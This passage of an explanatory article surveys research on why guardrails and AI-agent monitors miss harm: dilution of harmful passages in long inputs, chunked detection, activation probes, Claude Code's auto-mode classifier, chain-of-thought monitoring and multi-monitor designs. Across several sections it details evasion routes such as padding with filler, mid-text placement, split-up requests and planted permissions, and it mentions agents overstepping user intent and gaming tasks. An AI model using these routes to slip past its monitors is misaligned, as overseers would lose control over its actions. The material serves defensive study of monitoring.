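| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.14% | 25.86% | 14.50% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 55.50% | 9.09% | 7.27% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0.00% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B was the largest model tested, but size doesn't explain all the differences between models, since the 7B PolyGuard did much better than the 12B Llama Guard 4. WildGuard scored 0.09% partly because about 40% of its outputs at the longest length contained no readable verdict, and the researchers counted these as errors. A system that blocked the input whenever there was no readable verdict would catch more harmful texts, but would also block many harmless ones.

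Guardrails also caught harmful passages at the start or end of a prompt more often than those in the middle. The gap grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. An attacker who can choose where to put the passage can therefore evade guardrails more often than these averages suggest. When the filler was real chat conversations, computer code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text, the average recall of six guardrails still fell by 33 to 41 points between the shortest and longest inputs.

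An earlier study, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found a similar pattern at shorter lengths. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless social media sentences at random, numbered them and asked three general-purpose models to list the harmful ones. Recall fell as the lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models balanced recall and precision best when about a quarter of the text was harmful, and they found explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse. All three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and are now old.

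### Dilution or length?

Adding filler makes the text longer and makes the harmful passage a smaller share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues ran a control that used copies of the harmful passage as filler, so the text grew without diluting the harmful content. Average recall fell by 18 points, from 85.41% to 67.50%, compared with a 51-point drop when the filler was harmless.

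Dilution therefore seems to cause most of the loss, but about a third of it occurs without dilution. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeating a malicious prompt many times can make some small guardrails classify it as benign. The control measures the effect of length imperfectly, because every extra copy gives the guardrail another chance to detect the harm, and a text that repeats one request hundreds of times is unusual in itself.

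### How filler weakens the alarm

Because the weights in an attention head add up to one, filler takes attention away from the harmful passage. Suppose a text contains n harmful words and m filler words, and a head gives each harmful word r times the raw weight of a filler word. The harmful words then receive this share of the head's attention:

share = n · r / (n · r + m)

With 100 harmful words and r = 100, the harmful words get 98.5% of the head's attention in a text of 256 words but only 23.4% in one of 32,768. The head still gives each harmful word 100 times the weight of a filler word, but in the longer text filler words outnumber harmful ones by more than 300 to one.

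Chen and colleagues measured this share in six guardrails, at the last token before the verdict and averaged over all heads. It fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. When copies of the harmful passage replaced the filler, it rose instead. The researchers then measured how strongly each guardrail leaned towards an alarm:

margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

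A guardrail answers "unsafe" when the margin is positive. Harmless filler reduced the average margin in all six guardrails, and in several of them many harmful texts ended up with negative margins. With repeated passages, the margins mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

After the researchers adjusted for length, attention also correlated with margin (0.65), and margin with recall (0.83). This is consistent with a causal chain in which filler reduces attention, lower attention reduces the margin, and a lower margin changes the verdict. Correlations can't prove such a chain, so the researchers intervened on the guardrails directly.

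In the first experiment, researchers controlled which parts of a long text the guardrail could use. With the full text, recall was 47.8%. When they hid everything except the harmful passage and the guardrail's fixed instructions, recall rose to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and kept an equal amount of random filler instead, it fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input helps only if the harmful passage remains. The 24.0% recall without the passage also suggests that some of the guardrails' correct alarms did not depend on it.

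The second intervention targeted the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured harmful passages over filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in an equal number of random heads had almost no effect. These heads contribute to the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the 22 points gained by hiding the filler. Much of the loss in recall probably comes from other heads or earlier stages of the computation.

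### Why the first document might do most of the damage

This steady decline seems to conflict with She and colleagues' finding that adding one document caused most of the flips and adding more caused few others. Dilution may explain both results, but neither study tested this.

Suppose a harmful query has 15 words and each document has 170, about the minimum length in their experiment. Adding the first document cuts the query's share of the text from 100% to 8%. Adding the tenth cuts it only from 0.97% to 0.87%. If the guardrail responds to the query's share, most of the change in its output should come from the first few documents. Diluting the query much further requires making the text many times longer, as in the test by Chen and colleagues.

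The test also had no condition without added text, so its baseline may already include a drop in performance from the first added document. At 256 words, recall was 9 points lower with filler than with repeated passages.

Zhang and colleagues found that meaningless filler tended to have a larger effect on questions where the model was already unsure, although it could push the answer either way. Adding a first document might similarly flip the verdicts that were close to the threshold, while clearer cases might change only after much more dilution.

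Dilution can't explain every difference between the two studies. In the long-text experiment, filler on the same topic as the harmful passage lowered recall by about 2 to 4 points less than random filler did. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the dangerous subject. But for most of the guardrails that judged responses in the earlier experiment, relevant documents flipped the verdict more often than random ones did.

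### Scanning in pieces and sharpening attention

The simplest remedy for dilution is chunked detection. The guardrail checks the text in separate pieces of 64 to 512 words, and the system flags the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. This is a form of maximum pooling. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word piece, if no boundary splits the passage.

Attention sharpening changes the guardrail's computation and leaves the text whole. It divides the raw attention scores in selected heads by a temperature τ below one, which makes strong preferences stronger. In the formula above, this replaces r with r^(1/τ). At τ = 0.5, a hundredfold preference becomes ten-thousandfold, and the share of attention on the 100 harmful words in the longest text rises from 23.4% to 96.8%. Real filler is less uniform than in this example, and sharpening also strengthens a head's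 preference for any filler word that attracts attention. Sharpening requires access to the model's internal computation, whereas chunked detection works with any guardrail.

Neither method requires retraining. Chen and colleagues chose the settings for each guardrail based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. If a guardrail judged the whole text "unsafe", they kept that verdict. Across six guardrails and five test sets, chunked detection raised the average score from 61.8 to 83.6, and sharpening raised it to 74.3. The score was F1 on the three sets that included harmless texts and recall on the two that contained only attacks.

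These averages hide large differences. Chunked detection raised one Nemotron guardrail's score by 40 points but did not help PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust. Some of the gain also came from an easy test set of many-shot jailbreaks, prompts that precede the real request with a long series of harmful examples. Chunked detection caught all of them, but many of the pieces in such a prompt are harmful by themselves. The set also contained no harmless texts, so false alarms could not lower the score.

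### The price of many checks

Each additional piece is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a text has N pieces and each has an independent probability p of setting off a false alarm, the probability of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a guardrail checks a text in 50 pieces, with a false positive rate of 1% per piece, a harmless text has a 39.5% chance of being flagged. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.02% per piece, and therefore a much higher alarm threshold.

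Chen and colleagues found that chunked detection produced more false positives on longer texts. The average false positive rate was 14.2% for texts that fitted into one piece, 34.9% for texts of 64 pieces and 75.5% for texts of 512 pieces. The system with settings chosen by length limited this increase. On the main test, its false positive rate was 29.4%, compared with 16.9% for the ordinary guardrails and 21.9% with sharpening.

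Even these figures may be too favourable. Going from one piece to 64 raised the false positive rate by about 21 points, which implies a rate of roughly 0.4% per extra piece if the errors were independent. But most of those pieces were Wikipedia text that several guardrails had already classified as harmless. Ordinary documents are not filtered this way, and some, such as crime reports or medical records, would probably cause more false positives.

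Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a similar trade-off when models judged one sentence at a time. On one collection of comments, Llama 3 flagged 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% of the sentences it flagged were toxic. When models were given many sentences together, they missed more harmful ones, but the share of sentences they flagged was closer to the share that was actually harmful. The surrounding sentences may have helped the models estimate how common harmful content was, but not identify which sentences were harmful.

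Scanning in pieces also requires more computation. At the longest length, the chunked system processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single ordinary check, and the sharpened system processed 1.8 times as many.

### Harm that no single piece reveals

Checking a long text in chunks removes context along with the filler. Suppose a message gives a woman's home address on one page, describes her daily routine on another, and later asks when someone could approach her without witnesses. A guardrail might pass each chunk, although together they describe a plan to attack her. Overlapping the chunks would keep a passage that crosses a boundary whole, but would not bring together details thousands of words apart.

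This weakness matters because attackers already split requests into harmless-looking parts, which is one reason Anthropic moved to classifiers that assess a response together with the conversation. Checking the whole text as well as the pieces can help, but dilution weakens the whole-text check as the text grows. The tests by Chen and colleagues can't show how much split-up harm chunked detection would miss, because most of them placed one complete example in unrelated text.

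### Probes on very long inputs

Activation probes can suffer from dilution too, depending on how they pool their scores, and an attacker can exploit this. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) includes dilution among the adaptive attacks it tests on a probe that flags harmful prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of these probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or within large amounts of computer code. The harmless prompts in the long-input test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

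The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 100 tokens score +10 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the mean is −0.999, almost the same as for a text with no harmful request. This probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but its weights still have to add up to one, and it missed 87.88% of the attacks.

The researchers therefore proposed designs that use the highest token scores. Their MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which scores every token and keeps only its highest score. The probe adds up these maxima. Harmless tokens can't dilute a maximum, but in a prompt of a million tokens each head has a million chances to produce a misleadingly high score. One version missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

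A compromise worked better. The probe the researchers selected for further tests calculates a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and prevents text outside the window from diluting the average.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with mean pooling | 99.13% | 0.5% |
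| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The attention probe also did well when trained on long prompts, so its earlier failure was partly due to its training data. But training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute, and the window design achieved similar results when trained only on short prompts.

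A probe's ten-token window is also less isolated than a piece of text in chunked detection. The probe reads activations that Gemini computed after processing everything earlier in the prompt, so they can carry information about text far outside the window. Even so, the selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that escalated over several turns of conversation, compared with 13.51% for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also missed 42.46% of attacks disguised as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

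A guardrail could also reduce dilution by giving suspicious tokens more weight without relying entirely on the highest score. For example, it could weight each token by its harm score. Each harmless token would then pull the average down less, although a very large number of them could still outweigh a few harmful ones.

Setting a separate alarm threshold for each range of text lengths might also catch some of the harmful passages that guardrails miss, since some diluted inputs may still score higher than harmless texts of the same length even when they fall below a threshold chosen for short texts. These thresholds would be easy to add, but they would not help much when the score is a mean over 900,000 tokens, because a short harmful request then changes the score by less than the ordinary variation between harmless texts.

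## What follows for AI systems that monitor other AI systems?

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. Its monitor has to decide whether any of these actions, which are the targets here, is dangerous. The context can include the user's request, the agent's messages, the files and web pages it has opened, the output of earlier commands and, in some systems, the agent's reasoning. The agent wrote much of this context and selected more of it by choosing what to open, so a monitor that relies on it is relying partly on the system it has to check.

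An agent's explanation can mislead a monitor even if the agent is not deceptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor for its coding agent and gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user wanted, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. If an agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy, it will explain in good faith that deleting it is harmless, and a monitor that accepts the explanation will make the same mistake.

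### Sorting context by who controls it

PercepGuard was hardest to fool when the attacker could not alter the car's speed reading. Similarly, a monitor for AI agents should weigh each piece of context by who could have written or changed it.

| Context | Who can write or change it | How a monitor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's explanations and reasoning | The agent | To raise an alarm, but not to cancel one |
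| Web pages, emails and downloaded files | Outsiders, though the agent chooses which to open | To raise an alarm, but not to cancel one |
| Notes and logs that the agent can edit | The agent | To raise an alarm, but not to cancel one |
| The user's own messages | The user | To allow what the user clearly asked for |
| Permission records that the agent cannot edit | Administrators | To allow what the record covers |

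The first three rows apply the monotone constraint, so an agent's claim that it has permission could not cancel an alarm.

A monitor can misidentify who wrote an instruction. When a Claude Code agent delegates work to a second agent, its instructions appear where a user's message normally would. Every task then looks user-authorised to a monitor that watches only the second agent. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the monitor can still compare it with what the user asked for.

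### The cost of removing information

The simplest protection against misleading context is to withhold it from the monitor. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* explains that removing information makes a monitor harder to attack but also worse at its ordinary job. For example, a monitor that reads a program without the task description might not be able to tell whether a strange line is sabotage or what the user wanted.

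Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much context a monitor should see. The classifier in auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the results because outsiders can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Because the test restored both at once, it doesn't show which one made the classifier worse. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

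Leaving out the results also removes information the classifier may need. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or made it up.

The complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The message really did come from the user, so controlling who can write the context would not have prevented the mistake.

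A later change shows that adding context can also make a monitor harder to fool. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The overall miss rate on both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

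The added information describes the actual state of the system, whereas the agent's messages contain only its account of that state. But an agent that can edit a repository can change some of that state, so the information is only partly independent of the agent. Anthropic also made some rules apply in every context. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

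### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning is context that the agent controls, so it could mislead a monitor, but it can also reveal what the action alone does not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors tended to do better when the agent's reasoning was longer.

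Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of misleading context. They added one sentence to multiple-choice medical questions that either invented evidence for a wrong answer or asserted that the wrong answer was correct. The assertion was more effective. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after invented evidence.

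A weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, then monitored part of the collection. It read either the reasoning or the final response and estimated the probability that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. It did not see the added sentence or the correct answer. The researchers compared corrupted decisions with answers to the same questions without the added sentence, and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of these clean answers triggered a false alarm.

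| What the monitor read | Caught with general instructions | Caught with a description of typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning of gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 78% |
| Reasoning of a smaller DeepSeek model | 18% | 41% |
| Responses, best result | 18% | 32% |

The 78% is probably too optimistic, because Linzmayer and Elhadad developed the description of typical signs from the same data they used for the test. The figures for general instructions don't have this problem, and there the large model's reasoning still gave much better results than any response. The smaller model's reasoning was no more useful than its response until the monitor received the description.

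The comparison also leaves out a difficult group of harmless cases, in which an agent reads a false claim, considers it and rightly rejects it. Every clean answer came from a question without a misleading sentence, so the monitor could do well by detecting any sign of an outside claim. It would encounter the harder cases in practice, but the study does not measure how often they would cause false alarms.

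Final responses often did not reveal the added claim's influence. Depending on the model and the type of sentence, 10% to 93% of responses did not mention the claim, compared with 2% to 19% of the reasoning texts that the researchers could read. They could study only GPT-5.4's responses because its full reasoning is not available to outsiders. Corrupted decisions were harder to detect when the text did not mention the claim.

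The effect of the added sentence depended heavily on its stated source. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 points more often when the sentence attributed an assertion to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it attributed one to the patient. The attribution was part of the added text, so anyone could have written it. If a monitor responds the same way, it needs to get its information about sources from the system that delivers the documents.

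None of the models in this study was trying to hide anything, but an agent that knew about the monitor might write its reasoning differently. Some newer models are also harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI on a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with earlier models.

This also makes alarm counts harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour may well be the main reason, since OpenAI changed the model's training to improve it. But the number of correct flags is the number of misbehaviours multiplied by the monitor's recall, so if recall fell from 80% to 40%, correct flags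 would halve without any change in behaviour.

Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's messages is compatible with OpenAI's interest in the agent's reasoning. Anthropic calls the two approaches complementary because a monitor of actions can catch an agent that conceals its reasons, while a monitor of reasoning can catch bad intentions behind an action that looks harmless. The reasoning monitor should be able to add alarms but not cancel them, because a persuasive but false justification might otherwise get a dangerous action approved.

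### How reliable monitors are at present

Misleading context is an additional problem for monitors that already make many mistakes. AutoMonitor-Bench contains 1,505 tasks, each with one solution that contains misbehaviour and one that does not. The misbehaviour ranges from writing insecure code to passing a test without doing the real task. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models, whose miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%.

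They also examined whether a monitor does better when it has to quote evidence for an alarm.

| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with quotes | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four missed less misbehaviour, but only Qwen3-14B did so without raising more false alarms. Even the lower false alarm rates would be impractical if misbehaviour were rare. If 1% of solutions contained misbehaviour, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the simpler instructions would correctly flag eight or nine of every thousand solutions and wrongly flag about 356.

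Training helped mainly with the kind of misbehaviour in the training data. After a small Qwen model was trained on insecure code, it missed none of the insecure code, down from 59%, with 3% false alarms. But it missed 86% of coding solutions that gamed the task, up from 49%. Yang and colleagues tested mostly inexpensive models, all of them now old, so the best current models may be considerably more reliable.

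People are not necessarily better monitors than AI systems. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

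Frontier models used as monitors have also missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after very long stretches of harmless activity, much as the guardrails in LongGuard missed harmful passages in long texts. Auto mode may have avoided this problem partly because its classifier reads a shortened record, but the sessions in the coding study may also have been too short for it to appear.

### Combining two monitors

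A system can combine monitors that read the context with monitors that do not. Redwood Research suggests using several monitors, where one might read only the user's input, another only the model's output, and others a version with random parts left out. An attacker then has to mislead all of them at once.

Suppose one monitor reads only the action and catches 70% of dangerous ones. A second monitor also reads the context. It normally catches 90%, but only 50% when the context is misleading. Each wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, and the system raises an alarm if either monitor does. It therefore misses a dangerous action only when both monitors miss it. If their errors are independent:

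recall in normal context = 1 − 0.30 × 0.10 = 97%

recall in misleading context = 1 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 85%

false positive rate = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%

When the context is misleading, the second monitor's recall falls by 40 points, but the pair's recall falls by only 12. The pair also raises nearly twice as many false alarms. A fair comparison would therefore lower the second monitor's alarm threshold until its false alarm rate matched the pair's 3.96%, and then check how many dangerous actions it caught on its own.

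Independence is a strong assumption, because the same cases are often difficult for both monitors. An unusual command may be hard for either one to interpret, and different models may fail on the same inputs, as they did with the distracting passages of Amiraz and colleagues. If the weaker monitor also misses everything the better one misses, the pair catches no more than the better one alone.

| Context | Action-only monitor | Context monitor | Both, independent errors | Both, greatest overlap |
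|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| Misleading | 70% | 50% | 85% | 70% |

Even with the greatest overlap, the action-only monitor keeps recall at 70% in misleading context, because the context cannot change its verdict. Adding a second monitor that reads the same misleading context would not provide this protection.

Repeated checks by one monitor raise the same difficulty. A Redwood Research essay gives the example of a would-be terrorist who needs 100 answers from a model to build a biological weapon. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each query, the chance of catching at least one is 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). But similar queries from the same person are likely to succeed or fail together. If a disguise works on either all of the queries or none of them, and has a 5% chance of working on none, the chance of catching the person is still 5% after 100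 queries. Banning users once they are caught, as the essay proposes, makes it harder to find a working disguise by trial and error.

The result also depends on whether one alarm is enough. If both monitors in the example had to agree, independent errors would lower the false positive rate to 0.04%, but recall would be 63% in normal context and 35% in misleading context. Auto mode works roughly this way, because its second stage reviews only what the first flags and can overrule it. The second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Both stages read the same input, so the second offers little protection if that input is misleading.

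### Testing the same action in different surroundings

AutoMonitor-Bench keeps the task the same and changes the solution, which shows whether a monitor can recognise misbehaviour. To test whether context can mislead the monitor, testers need to keep the action the same and change what surrounds it. They also need to include changes that should affect the verdict, as in the earlier table of two opposite errors.

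| Change around a dangerous action | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The agent adds a confident explanation | The alarm remains |
| Hours of harmless work come first | The alarm remains |
| A genuine permission for another project appears | The alarm remains |
| The permission record now covers the action | The alarm stops |

In the medical study, Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote true and false versions of each added sentence. All three models chose the correct answer more than 88% of the time when the added sentence supported it. A test that used only true sentences would have made the models look reliable, although they also often followed false ones. Tests of a monitor should also include genuine and invented permissions in the same wording, which the monitor can tell apart only by checking a record.

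Testers should report new misses and new false alarms separately instead of combining them into one total of flipped verdicts. They should also run the monitor several times on the same input to measure how often its verdict changes at random. A monitor that randomly misses an action on 2% of runs would miss it at least once in ten runs about 18% of the time, even if the context had no effect.

Testers should report a monitor's worst-case recall, the share of dangerous actions it catches in all the surroundings tested, alongside its average recall. Suppose they place 100 dangerous actions in ten different surroundings each, and the monitor misses 100 of the 1,000 combinations. Its average recall is 90%, however the misses are distributed. If it misses the same ten actions in all their surroundings, it catches the other 90 everywhere, so worst-case recall is also 90%. But if it misses each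 action in exactly one of its ten surroundings, worst-case recall is zero, and an attacker who could find the right surroundings would always succeed.

Testing ten surroundings gives only an upper limit on worst-case recall, because a harder search might find one that lowers recall further. Developers also need fresh cases after each improvement, like the attacks that Apollo Research kept from Anthropic, because a monitor may have learned to handle only the examples its developers have already seen.

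### How far the results from images apply

Image detectors and language models share some weaknesses, such as mixing evidence about the target with its context and losing some of that evidence in pooling. The image research is therefore a good source of ideas for tests and defences.

The numbers from image attacks do not transfer so easily to monitors that read text. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels in tiny steps, but text consists of separate words, which makes this kind of optimisation harder. The attacker may also have no copy of the monitor. But text normally reaches a monitor exactly as written, so the practical difficulties that weakened printed patches are no reason to expect attacks on language models to be weaker.

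Unlike a corner patch, text can also mislead a monitor through its meaning, as when it contains a false permission or a sincere but mistaken explanation. A monitor cannot simply ignore distant text, as YOLOv2 with a smaller receptive field ignored distant pixels, because the user's instructions may appear hundreds of pages before the action they authorise.

For these reasons, the tests of guardrails with added documents and long texts are better evidence about language-model monitors than any result from an object detector. The exception is a monitor that reads the screenshots of an agent operating a computer, because that monitor is an image recognition system, and a web page could contain an optimised pattern that reaches it without being degraded by printing. Adding a second monitor that reads only the agent's commands would limit the damage if the commands show what the agent is doing,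 but a command to click at a screen position shows very little without the screenshot.
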